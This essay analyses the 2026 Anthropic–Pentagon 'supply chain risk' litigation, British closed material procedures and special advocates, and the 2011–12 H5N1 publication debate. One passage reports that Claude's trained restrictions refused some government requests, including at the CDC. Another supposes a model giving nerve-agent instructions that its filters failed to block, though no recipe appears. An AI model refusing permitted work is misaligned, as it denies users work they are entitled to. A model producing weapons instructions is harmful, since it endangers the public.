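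Most of what is known about the next few days comes from *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The two sides mostly did not dispute the facts it sets out. On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the whole government. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions, which would mean treating the company as essential to national security. Amodei published his refusal on 26 February.

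### The announcement and the reasons

On the afternoon of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. On Truth Social, he called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" that had tried to strong-arm the military. About an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that Anthropic had shown "arrogance and betrayal". He directed his department to designate the company a supply chain risk and forbade every military contractor to do any business with it, writing, "This decision is final." Neither post described a technical fault in Claude or a way Anthropic could sabotage it.

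The explanations then reached people in this order:

| Date in 2026 | What officials wrote | Who received it |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | The two posts | The public, including Anthropic |
| 2 March | The four-page memorandum on the risk | Pentagon officials |
| 3 March | The formal determination, and letters announcing it | Pentagon officials and committees of Congress |
| 4 March | Notices dated 3 March, giving the findings in the words of the statutes | Anthropic |
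| 19 March | The determination dated 3 March | Anthropic, by its own account |

Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March, so it went to court before it had seen the case against it.

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote the memorandum and had also been negotiating the contract with Amodei. His main fear was that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if the company thought one of its limits had been crossed. The Pentagon would then be relying on "a black box controlled by a hostile party".

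Michael also explained why a contract dispute had become a threat to national security. He said Anthropic had insisted on limits stricter than the law, asked for "an approval role" in operational decisions, and grown "increasingly hostile" in the press during negotiations. He also said its leaders had questioned the use of Claude in an operation that the existing contract plainly allowed.

### What the two statutes require

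Hegseth relied on two laws that let officials keep a risky supplier out of government computer systems. Congress wrote the first, 10 U.S.C. 3252, because it worried in 2010 that a global computer industry had left military networks open to attack. The law covers national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or weapons. It applies only if the risk is that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it.

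Under Section 3252, the Secretary must consult procurement officials and then find in writing that excluding the supplier is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. He must tell the relevant committees of Congress which less intrusive measures he considered and why he rejected them. Pentagon rules also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. The Secretary does not have to warn the supplier, and he may limit disclosure of his grounds if he finds that disclosing them would pose a greater risk to national security than withholding them. Lin thought Congress had not required a warning because it expected most of these suppliers to be foreign adversaries without constitutional rights.

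The second law, 41 U.S.C. 4713, dates from 2018. It applies to agencies generally and covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to spy on, deny or disrupt its use. The agency head must make the same two findings in writing. The supplier must also get notice and a chance to respond before the decision or, if an urgent national security interest requires immediate action, as soon as practicable afterwards. The notice may leave out grounds that are too sensitive to share, and if the supplier sues, the government shows any classified evidence only to the judges. Only the D.C. Circuit hears these cases.

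Both laws therefore require a written reason, unlike the export-control law behind the June order against Anthropic. Both also let officials withhold sensitive parts of that reason from the company.

### The leading case on pretext

American judges rarely ask whether an official's stated reason is sincere. The main exception is *Department of Commerce v. New York*, a 2019 Supreme Court case. Wilbur Ross, then Commerce Secretary, had decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census. He said the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. But the evidence showed that Ross had wanted the question since soon after he took office, and that his staff had looked for a department that would request it.

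Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that Ross had the power to add the question and enough evidence to make doing so reasonable. The Court still sent the decision back, because the voting-rights explanation did not match the record of how he had made it. Roberts wrote that agencies must give reasons so that courts and the public can examine them, and that accepting contrived ones "would defeat the purpose of the enterprise". The administration later dropped the question.

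The test is hard to meet because officials are allowed to favour a result before they study it and to have political motives alongside the stated one. A challenger must show that the stated explanation doesn't fit the rest of the record. Four justices would not have accepted even this test. One of them, Clarence Thomas, objected that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action only because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason.

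### How the California court tested the memorandum

On 27 August 2026, Lin ruled on the two posts and the designation under Section 3252, and found strong evidence of pretext in the dates. Hegseth announced the result on a Friday, Michael dated his memo the following Monday, and Hegseth signed the determination on the Tuesday. Apart from a contractor's preliminary report, every document supporting the designation dated from that Monday or Tuesday or was written for the lawsuit. The contractor's report came two days after Hegseth's ultimatum and contained no evidence of the risks he later cited. Before that weekend, officials had worked with Anthropic for years without recording any supply-chain concerns, and had cleared it for Top Secret work after eighteen months of vetting.

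The government replied that a secretary may prefer an outcome before the formal process begins. It cited *Biden v. Texas* (2022), in which the Supreme Court accepted an agency's second decision to end an immigration policy. Lin pointed out that the agency in that case had spent six weeks reconsidering.

The *Chenery* rule against after-the-fact reasons is hard to apply here because Michael wrote his memo after the announcement but before the formal determination. Lin called it a close question whether Hegseth's post was itself the final decision. If it was, all the official reasons came too late. She didn't have to decide, because she thought the designation was unlawful either way.

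Her second kind of evidence was the government's conduct. Hegseth had threatened to treat the company as essential days before he called it a danger. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." From April, officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its new model for finding security flaws, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun using it.

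The email is the strongest of these pieces of evidence, because the man who had just described Anthropic as an unacceptable threat was still trying to buy from it. The discussions about Mythos are weaker evidence because they came weeks later, and a government may accept some risk from a supplier whose product it badly needs.

Lin also checked the memo's claims about the technology. Anthropic's executives gave sworn evidence that a model does not change once it is installed on Pentagon systems, and that the company cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or see what users type. They said the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before installing it. The government offered nothing to contradict this.

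On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic might well shut Claude off during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he wrote only about the risk from updates. By the summer, government lawyers were arguing that Anthropic might poison a future version, and said that access to installed models was "not DoW's true concern".

Michael's other claims proved weaker when he had to explain them. The "approval role" was Anthropic's offer to consider exceptions to its limits if officials telephoned the company. The complaint about an operation was based on a remark that an unnamed Anthropic executive had made to a software supplier. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

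The fear of a poisoned update is more serious. Government lawyers argued that an AI model is "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't inspect it like a piece of hardware, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Ordinary tests can miss a well-hidden flaw, but this is true of every AI company's models, so it could not explain why Hegseth had singled out Anthropic. The only difference the government could point to was its distrust of Anthropic, which the memo had tied to the company's statements in the press.

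### The legal grounds for Lin's ruling

On free speech, Lin asked whether Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial motive for the government's actions. If so, the government had to prove that it would have done the same without the criticism. She treated the memo's complaints about the press as direct evidence of motive. The government said it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the term quietly.

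Part of her answer to this is weak. She concluded that accepting the term would not have spared Anthropic the designation, because the government now feared that the company might alter its models whatever the contract said. But Hegseth had told Amodei in February that a refusal would trigger the designation, which implies that accepting the term would have prevented it. His ultimatum still undermines the sabotage theory, because a company planning to sabotage its software could have accepted the term.

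On due process, Lin held that the government had damaged Anthropic's reputation and taken away its right to compete for federal work. Since nothing was urgent, officials should first have shown the company their unclassified evidence and let it reply. She cited *Ralls* and a more recent D.C. Circuit decision about Hesai, a Chinese company the Pentagon had listed as a military company. The memo rested on a basic misunderstanding of how Anthropic delivers its models, which the company could have corrected at once. The government argued that Section 3252 allowed it to limit disclosure, but it gave no indication that sensitive information had prevented it from warning Anthropic, and it had filed its entire record publicly.

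The Pentagon had also broken the statute's rules. Hegseth asserted that no milder measure was available, but no document discussed one. Six identical letters to congressional committees also omitted the required discussion of milder measures. The risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating against the company, although Pentagon rules assign such assessments to the under secretary for intelligence. Lin refused to treat these errors as harmless, because with fuller information Hegseth might have changed his mind and Congress might have intervened.

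Lin also held that Anthropic was not a "supply chain risk" under Section 3252, which covers covert attacks, not a supplier's open refusal of a contract term. The government admitted that no statute allowed Hegseth to bar contractors from all business with the company. Anthropic lost its separate claim that Trump had exceeded the powers of his office. Like her earlier *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the ruling left the Pentagon free to lawfully switch suppliers.

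Joel Thayer, who had filed a brief supporting the government in the other case, thought the judge had underestimated the military's problem. Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier who keeps control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty about whether its product will work when needed. This is a good reason to buy from another supplier, but it doesn't explain the order for military contractors to stop all business with Anthropic, including work unrelated to the military.

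### Why the Washington court upheld the exclusion

The D.C. Circuit had refused in April to suspend the exclusion under Section 4713 while it considered the case. NTD reported that the judges called some of the questions novel and difficult, including whether the Pentagon's urgency justified its shortened procedure. But according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the danger of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war.

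Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote the D.C. Circuit's final ruling of 25 September, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). He started from a different worry, that the Pentagon could not be sure Claude would perform when needed. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The two sides had also disputed whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an operation abroad. This reasoning does not depend on Anthropic being able to reach an installed model.

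Lin knew of one such refusal. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Lin saw no sign of malice. Katsas considered malice irrelevant. He read "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. He focused on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a commentary from a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court.

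Judge Karen Henderson, who wrote the *Ralls* opinion, dissented. She argued that Congress had aimed the law at people who subvert systems deliberately and by deception. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a supply chain risk just by being willing to enforce a contract limit that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise argued that the majority had relied on a dictionary for key points when Congress's own account of the threat supported the opposite conclusion.

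Henderson's objection is persuasive, because Katsas's definition would cover almost any supplier that limits how customers use its software and can enforce those limits. But the statute's text gives Katsas some support, because Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 when it could have copied "an adversary" from the earlier law.

The majority also rejected the free-speech claim, in a passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Katsas noted that the Pentagon had kept buying from Anthropic even though the company had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding. Negotiations continued after Amodei published a long essay in January calling for limits on AI weapons. Officials acted only when the company refused the contract term. Katsas called Hegseth's language "pungent" but thought such rhetoric rarely helps a judge decide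 whether an official acted lawfully.

Lin and Katsas drew opposite conclusions from the same few days. Amodei's statement of 26 February both criticized the Pentagon publicly and rejected the term, so we cannot tell from its date which one provoked the response. Katsas is more convincing about January, when criticism alone brought no punishment. Lin's strongest evidence is the memo, in which Michael listed hostility in the press among his reasons for thinking the risk had grown.

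On due process, Katsas found that the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic of the exclusion and the reasons for it, then given the company a fair chance to contest it. If Anthropic's dates are right, the determination took sixteen days to arrive. Foretek (2026) reported in *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* that the Pentagon reaffirmed the designation on 3 June and that Anthropic filed a second petition to challenge that decision. By September, the judges were reviewing a decision that officials had confirmed after Anthropic had a chance to answer.

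### Where the two rulings part

| | California, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| What the court reviewed | The two posts and the Section 3252 designation | The Section 4713 exclusion |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does openly limiting a product's use count? | No | Yes |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
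| Chance to respond | Anthropic should have had it beforehand | A chance afterwards was enough |
| Result | Unlawful | Upheld |

The statutes explain part of the difference. Section 4713 is broader than Section 3252, and it expressly lets officials act first and hear from the supplier later when the matter is urgent. Lin also reviewed a more extreme set of orders, including one that the government would not defend. But Henderson read Section 4713 much as Lin read Section 3252, so the wording did not determine the result. The statutes also can't explain the disagreement about free speech, since the same First Amendment applies in both courts.

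The judges' disagreement over deference matters more. Katsas said that judges owe the Pentagon "more deference" on assessments of national security. Lin accepted the principle but held that even the greatest deference could not justify a finding with no articulable basis. They differ most on questions nobody can answer. At the hearing in May, Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", and Katsas said that the model was still unpredictable, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. If that uncertainty counts against the supplier, the Pentagon can exclude almost any AI company. Lin counted it against the government, which had to explain why this supplier was worse than the others.

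The rest of the disagreement comes from what each court thought the Pentagon was really concerned about. Michael's memo contained a false claim about remote control, a complaint about the press, and a plausible worry that Anthropic's limits would constrain the military. Lin concentrated on the first two, while the majority upheld the exclusion because of a worry much like the third. Judges will tend to side with Katsas if they think one adequate reason is enough, and with Lin if they think an improper reason was decisive.

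Secret evidence seems to have played no part in either ruling. The government's whole record was on Lin's public docket. In the Washington case, none of the docket entries that the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists up to August are marked as classified or sealed. The judges disagreed even though the evidence was public, so a special advocate or a private reading of documents would not have resolved their disagreement.

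Both disputes may continue. The government appealed against Lin's preliminary order in April, and the parties agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. No appeal against her final judgment was publicly known by early December. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own supply chain, but Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's other government work and its private business with military contractors.

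### What the written reasons made possible

The four pages contained enough detail to test much of the government's reasoning. After Michael claimed that Anthropic could shut Claude off, two of the company's executives were able to explain under oath why it could not, and the government stopped relying on the claim. Nobody could test the evaluation that Kessler mentioned to Congress in July in this way, because he never said what it had found.

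The memo was much less useful to Anthropic at the time, because officials withheld it until after the company sued. If Michael had sent it on 2 March and waited a week, he would have learned before Hegseth signed anything that his main fear was unfounded. The Pentagon might still have excluded Claude, but it would have had to defend that choice on the narrower ground that Katsas later accepted.

Officials may learn from the case to hide their motives better. Lin found pretext largely because Hegseth announced the result first, insulted the company in public, and left complaints about the press in the file. A more careful secretary would avoid social media, wait a few weeks, and sign a memo that discussed only reliability. Judges would then find a bad motive much harder to detect and would have to rely on whether the technical claims were true.

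## Secret hearings and special advocates in Britain and Europe

In the TikTok case, Justice Gorsuch suggested looking for a way to use classified evidence that still lets the other side answer it. Britain has tried to do this since 1997 with special advocates, security-cleared lawyers who see closed evidence and argue about it on behalf of the person it concerns. The government shows closed evidence to the judge but not to that person. Parliament first used special advocates in deportation appeals, then extended them to cases about terrorism suspects and frozen assets and, in 2013, to almost any civil case in the higher courts.

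The 2013 extension followed a government defeat in the Supreme Court. Former Guantánamo Bay detainees had sued the British security services, and in 2011 the court held in *Al Rawi* that judges could not hear closed evidence in an ordinary damages claim unless Parliament allowed it. The government could still protect a secret document through public interest immunity, but this removes the document from the case, so neither side can use it. Ministers said this forced them to pay to settle claims they might have defeated. In *Legislative Scrutiny*, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights was not persuaded that many cases needed the new procedure.

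### How a British closed hearing works

Suppose a man challenges the Home Secretary's decision to cancel his passport because of suspected links to terrorism. Under the Justice and Security Act 2013, the Home Secretary first asks the judge to declare that closed evidence may be used in the case. Before applying, she must have considered claiming public interest immunity. The judge must find that someone would otherwise have to disclose material that would damage national security, and that a declaration serves the "fair and effective administration of justice". Harm to diplomatic relations or the economy is not enough. The judge doesn't need to see all the secret material at this stage.

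The Attorney General, the government's chief legal adviser, appoints the special advocate. The man's own lawyers can ask for someone by name. Officials run a "taint check" to see whether the advocate learned anything in an earlier secret case that she might accidentally reveal. She represents the man's interests but, in the words of the Act, "is not responsible to" him, so he cannot instruct or dismiss her as he could his own lawyer.

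The special advocate can talk to the man freely until officials give her the closed evidence. Before then, neither of them knows what it contains, so she has to guess what to ask him. Once she has it, the court rules published by the Ministry of Justice forbid her to discuss the case with him or his lawyers unless the government agrees or the judge permits it. The government sees any message she proposes to send. The man can still write to her through his lawyer, but without permission she may only acknowledge receipt. When there are two special advocates, officials sometimes give the evidence to only one, so that the other can keep talking to him.

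The advocate then tries to get as much of the closed evidence as possible disclosed. She and the government's lawyers list the passages they disagree about, and the judge rules on them. Officials may agree to reword a passage or to send the man a question that points him towards the issue. But the judge must let the government withhold anything that would damage national security if disclosed, however much it would help the man. The judge must consider ordering a gist, or summary, of the withheld evidence, but the gist must not damage national security either.

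On their own, these provisions guarantee the man nothing, but the Act also says that it does not require any court to breach Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the right to a fair trial. Judges have used that right to require a minimum gist in some cases. If the judge refuses permission to withhold something, the government may still keep it secret, but the judge can then stop it from relying on a point in its case or make it concede one.

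The hearing has an open part and a closed part. The man and his lawyers leave before the closed part, in which the special advocate questions the government's witnesses. The man has good reason not to testify in the open part, because he can't tell which of his answers the closed evidence seems to contradict. The judge then writes an open judgment for everyone and, if some of the reasons are secret, a closed one for the government and the special advocate. The government has five days to object to anything in the draft open judgment, and the special advocate can argue that parts of the closed judgment belong in the open one.

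### How much the person must be told

The minimum gist requirement comes from *A v United Kingdom*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in February 2009. Britain had detained foreign terrorism suspects without charge after the September 2001 attacks, and the court considered whether nine of them had been able to challenge their detention fairly. It held that a special advocate was useful only if the detainee knew enough about the allegations to give "effective instructions".

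Five of the nine had known enough about the allegations to answer them. The open evidence against them included purchases of particular equipment and meetings with named people at stated times and places, so they could offer an alibi or an innocent explanation. The other four had not known enough. One of them, for example, had seen evidence of large sums passing through his bank account, but the evidence connecting the money to terrorism was secret.

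Four months later, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, applied the rule in *Secretary of State v AF (No 3)*. AF was under a control order, which confined him to his home for much of the day and limited whom he could meet. The government argued that there should be no fixed minimum of disclosure, because if the secret evidence was overwhelming, telling the suspect about it would make no difference. Lord Phillips answered that judges often can't be sure of this, since a suspicion may come from a misunderstanding that the suspect could clear up. He added that a suspect's family and friends will resent a penalty that nobody explains to them, and that the public should not have to take justice on trust.

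Under *AF (No 3)*, the government may keep its sources and the details of its evidence secret, but it must either disclose the substance of the allegations, even if that would damage national security, or drop them. The Home Secretary later revoked AF's control order instead of telling him more. Lord Hoffmann thought the European court was wrong and that its decision might destroy the control order system, but he accepted that Britain had to follow it.

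In *Tariq v Home Office* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the government did not have to give the claimant a gist of its closed evidence. Kashif Tariq was an immigration officer. The Home Office suspended him and withdrew his security clearance after police arrested his brother and a cousin over a plot to blow up transatlantic airliners. Nobody suggested that Tariq was involved, but officials feared that others might pressure him to misuse his position. He sued for racial and religious discrimination, and the Home Office relied partly on closed evidence in its defence.

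The majority distinguished Tariq's case from AF's because Tariq was seeking compensation and his liberty was not at stake. If the Home Office had had to choose between disclosing its evidence and giving up its defence, it might have had to pay for discrimination that never happened. Lord Kerr dissented, arguing that people cannot answer a case they do not know and that a special advocate cannot do it for them. In 2018 the European Court of Human Rights rejected Tariq's complaint.

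The amount at stake is an odd guide to whether someone needs a gist, since Tariq might have been able to correct a mistake about his own family as easily as AF could correct one about his movements. The stakes do measure how much harm an uncorrected mistake would cause. The consequences of dropping the case also differ, because AF got his ordinary freedom back, whereas Tariq would have received public money. But this reasoning leaves a lot of room for argument about cases in between, such as a cancelled passport or a ruined business.

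### Bank Mellat

In October 2009 the Treasury banned British financial firms from dealing with Bank Mellat, a large Iranian bank that it accused of helping to finance Iran's nuclear and missile programmes. An earlier law allowed closed evidence in this case, and The Civil Procedure Rules 1998 had a separate section for proceedings under that law. In 2010 the Court of Appeal held that the bank was entitled to the same minimum gist as AF, even though the ban threatened only its business.

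When the case reached the Supreme Court in 2013, the Treasury's lawyers said the justices needed to read the trial judge's closed judgment. A majority decided the court had the power to do so, and it held a short closed session. Lord Neuberger then wrote that nothing in the closed judgment could have affected the outcome. He told lawyers to think harder before asking for closed sessions, and appeal judges to be slower to grant them. He also told trial judges to say in their open judgments, as far as they could, which conclusions depended on closed evidence.

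The Court went on to strike down the ban for two reasons, neither of which depended on secret evidence. The Treasury had not justified singling out one bank when the danger it described could come from any Iranian bank, and it had not let this bank respond before imposing the ban. The justices could not have known that the closed session was unnecessary without holding it, but the Treasury's lawyers had already read the judgment and still asked for the session.

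### The European Union's version

The Court of Justice of the European Union set out its own rules in two cases in the summer of 2013. *ZZ* concerned a French and Algerian national who had lived in Britain for fifteen years. In 2006 the Home Office refused to let him back in on security grounds, and a British tribunal upheld the refusal, giving most of its reasons in a closed judgment. The Court of Justice held that officials must always tell such a person "the essence of the grounds", though they may keep the evidence secret if disclosing it would endanger security.

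The judge in such a case must also decide whether the secrecy is justified. If it is not justified and officials still refuse to disclose the evidence, the judge may rely only on evidence the person has seen. If the secrecy is justified, the judge may consider the secret evidence but must consider how far to discount it because nobody could answer it.

*Kadi II* applied similar principles to Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whose assets the EU had frozen after the United Nations listed him as an associate of al-Qaeda. EU officials gave him the UN's summary of its reasons but had no evidence of their own. The court said that at least one of the reasons needed a solid factual basis, and that it would not consider evidence that officials refused to show even to the judges. Most of the reasons were specific enough for Kadi to answer, and he won because officials had no evidence to counter his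 answers. A gist is therefore not enough protection unless a judge can also check the evidence behind it.

Under the British minimum, ministers must either explain an allegation or drop it. The EU rules require the explanation, but a judge can give less weight to secret evidence without ignoring it. Both give the person more than the American rule in *Ralls*, which requires no gist.

### What the advocates and the official reviewer found

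Sir Duncan Ouseley, a retired High Court judge, examined the first five years of the 2013 Act in the Ministry of Justice's *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure* (2022). Between June 2013 and June 2018 there were 54 applications for a declaration, 35 in England and Wales and 19 in Northern Ireland. Judges refused very few. Once a case met the Act's conditions, no judge used the remaining discretion to refuse, and none revoked a declaration.

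Ouseley concluded that the Act was working broadly as Parliament intended, and found no evidence that ministers had used it merely to hide embarrassing information. He noted that closed evidence sometimes helps the person suing. Campaigners against arms sales to Saudi Arabia won in the Court of Appeal because closed material rebutted the usual presumption that officials had acted properly. Under public interest immunity, that material would almost certainly have been excluded from the case.

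The special advocates were much more critical. They told Ouseley that the procedure could never be fair, and that its only defence was that the alternatives were sometimes even less fair. They also disputed that it had achieved its purpose, which was to let ministers fight damages claims that they would otherwise have had to settle. In five years, no such claim went to trial and nearly all were settled. Ouseley replied that the procedure at least gave both sides a better understanding of the evidence when they settled.

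Many of the advocates' complaints were about the government's conduct during a case. They said it tended to withhold whole documents and leave them to argue for the release of individual passages, so the person they represented had less to discuss with them before contact stopped. Disclosure could take more than a year. Government lawyers also kept the advocates out of settlement talks, where nobody else could contradict what the government said about its secret case. When an advocate asked for permission to tell the person what she thought of his chances, officials often objected, especially if she was optimistic. The government complained that advocates were using such requests to disclose closed material.

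The advocates also had trouble finding closed judgments, a small example of secret law that only a few people were allowed to read. Ministers had promised a searchable database of summaries of these judgments, but the project lapsed soon after 2012. The Royal Courts of Justice in London had a library of closed judgments, mostly on paper in a secure area, but when Ouseley inspected it, no advocate, government lawyer or judge had ever used it. Government lawyers sometimes cited closed judgments they remembered from earlier cases. Ouseley doubted that this gave them a real advantage, because advocates could do the same.

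The most urgent of Ouseley's twenty recommendations were for better staffing, training and premises for the advocates, particularly in Northern Ireland. He rejected a proposal to publish closed judgments once they were no longer sensitive. The Bingham Centre's *Submission to Closed Material Procedures Review* (2021), from a research centre on the rule of law, had asked for periodic reviews to decide which could be released. Ouseley thought the benefit would be marginal and that the losing side might try to reopen old cases. His response seems too dismissive. The families in *Reynolds* were eventually able to check a claim of secrecy that judges had accepted, but without later publication nobody outside the system can do so.

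Ministers responded to his report about eighteen months later, in the UK Government's *Closed material procedure* (2024). They accepted most of the recommendations and promised two databases, one of summaries and one of full closed judgments. They refused to let special advocates attend settlement talks, saying that these usually concern only open matters and take place in buildings unsuitable for people who know secret material. McCullough, a leading special advocate, had made his return to the role conditional on the reforms. In *Washed-up* (2024), he described his "profound disappointment" and objected that ministers had promised improvements before and had again given few dates or concrete steps.

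In October 2025 the Civil Procedure Rule Committee agreed to a rule that lets a special advocate file her own secret grounds of challenge, based on evidence that the person she represents has never seen. By June 2026 the court rules included this change and a shortcut for sending messages that the government approves.

### What would work for a halted AI model

An AI company could already face this procedure in Britain. The Act covers any civil case in the High Court, so it would apply if a minister ordered a developer to switch off a model and the developer sued. Judges have used it for economic measures before. *R (Sarkandi) v Secretary of State for Foreign and Commonwealth Affairs* (Richards, 2015) concerned a British proposal that the EU sanction people it linked to Iran's nuclear programme. Disclosing a recipe for a nerve agent would very probably count as damaging to national security.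 Disclosing a whistleblower's name or a rival's trade secrets usually would not, so a judge would have to protect those in other ways.

The gist would also work well for AI safety decisions. For the halted model, the company might be told that on 4 May four people with no training in chemistry used the public version, that it gave them working instructions for a nerve agent, and that the company's filters did not block the instructions. This reveals neither the testers' questions nor the recipe. The company could still reply that the testers had an old version, that somebody had turned the filters off, or that the instructions would not work. But it would need the questions to repair the model.

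It is uncertain whether a British judge would insist on this gist. The company would rely on *Bank Mellat*, in which a business facing ruinous restrictions was entitled to a gist. The government would rely on *Tariq* and argue that nobody's liberty was at stake. The company has the better argument if the order shuts down its main product, and a weaker one if the order only delays a release by a few weeks.

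The government would also find it much harder to drop the case than it did with AF. Police can keep watching one man after his control order ends, but if a minister abandons an order against a model, everyone who wants the recipe can use the model again. Judges might therefore prefer something like the EU approach, which would let them give secret test results less weight without discarding them. European courts would probably apply that approach to a shutdown under the EU's AI Act.

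Special advocates are barristers, so they would be less useful to an AI company than the gist. Two Anthropic executives rebutted the Pentagon's claim that the company could shut Claude off, and a special advocate who could not talk to them might never have found out that the claim was false. She could call her own expert, but Ouseley found that advocates had done this in only one case.

It might be better to give security clearance to some of the company's own staff. British judges have considered "confidentiality rings", in which a party's ordinary lawyers see the secret evidence and promise not to pass it on, but have not used them for national security material under the 2013 Act. One objection is that the client still doesn't know the case and so cannot instruct the lawyers. This is a serious problem for a terrorism suspect, whom the government would never let into the ring, but a smaller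 one for a company, which could include two or three of its engineers. They already work with the model, so they might learn little from the evidence that they couldn't discover themselves. A ring would not be safe if the evidence came from one of their colleagues or concerned a spy inside the company.

The timetable would be the hardest thing to adapt. The US ban on the two Claude models lasted eighteen days, less time than a British special advocate now has just to file her secret grounds of challenge. For the procedure to be useful in a short shutdown, a judge would have to rule on the gist within days, and the advocate and a technical expert would need security clearance in advance. Britain has struggled to find enough cleared lawyers and court staff for about ten new cases a year.

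## Bird flu research and reasons too dangerous to publish

In December 2011 an American advisory board had to explain publicly why it had advised two scientific journals to print papers on bird flu without their methods. Its explanation would also reach anyone who might want to misuse the information it was withholding. British and European judges, by contrast, have worked out how much of a secret case to tell one person or company.

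The papers concerned H5N1, a virus that rarely infects people but had killed 59% of those known to have caught it. Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands had submitted one paper to Science, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin the other to Nature. Both teams had altered the virus so that it could spread between mammals, because they wanted to know whether it might one day do so naturally. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of experts on research that people could misuse, to read the papers before publication. The board could only advise. It could discuss the methods freely with the researchers, who had written them, but it had to decide what to tell the public.

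### How the board explained the restriction

The board announced its advice on 20 December 2011 and published a fuller explanation on 31 January 2012, according to the list of official statements in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). The two-page explanation contained nothing that would help anyone make the virus.

The members said they feared that a person, an organisation or a government could follow the published methods, make a similar virus and start a pandemic, perhaps a deadlier one than the influenza of 1918. They admitted that this risk was hard to estimate, because it depends on what such people want, what they can do and how well prepared health services are. They weighed this risk against the value of warning governments, which could now prepare for H5N1 spreading efficiently between mammals. Before these experiments, nobody had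 known whether it ever could. The members concluded that full publication would do more harm than good, and that the journals could keep most of the benefit by printing only the main result. They acknowledged that other scientists would then be unable to repeat the work.

The board's original advice also included a secure system for sharing the methods with people who had a legitimate need to know, according to CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012). But participants in later discussions concluded that nobody could build such a system quickly, if at all. This probably made the restriction harder to defend, because the remaining options were to share the methods with everyone or with almost no one.

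Other experts could dispute the board's judgment of the risks and benefits without repeating anything dangerous. In February the World Health Organization (WHO) convened a panel made up mostly of international flu specialists. New Hampshire Public Radio (2012) reported that the panel reached the opposite conclusion and stressed how much the experiments could help countries prepare for a pandemic.

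### The reversal in March

At the WHO meeting the authors presented unpublished data and clarified several points, and they revised their papers afterwards. The US government then called the board back for a closed meeting on 29 and 30 March. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the members considered the revised papers, a discussion with the authors, non-public information about the spread of the virus, and a classified security briefing. They voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper once he had made some scientific clarifications.

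The majority's main reason was that the revised papers were not "immediately enabling", meaning that nobody could use them to cause harm in the near future. As these members read the data, neither paper described a virus that was both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air between mammals. They said that any details enabling someone to build such a virus should not be published. They also thought the findings might help officials watch for dangerous strains and choose vaccines. And they worried that other countries would think the United States was withholding information they needed, and would cooperate less.

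The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper was "immediately and directly enabling", because they believed his virus could spread and was as dangerous as before. They also doubted that the benefits would come soon. The virus might evolve differently in nature, so officials who focused on the laboratory results could miss the changes that mattered. Existing surveillance was too weak to catch a fast-spreading strain in time.

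On 20 April the Health Secretary accepted the board's advice, according to NSABB's *U.S. Government Policies, Materials and Activities*.

The board published its reasons both times, so readers could compare them, and the test seems to have changed. In January the members asked whether the harm of publishing exceeded the benefits. In March they favoured publication unless someone could directly misuse the information to create a significant, near-term risk, or the danger was too great for any benefit to justify. The March test makes publication harder to restrict, and the board did not say why it had changed the wording.

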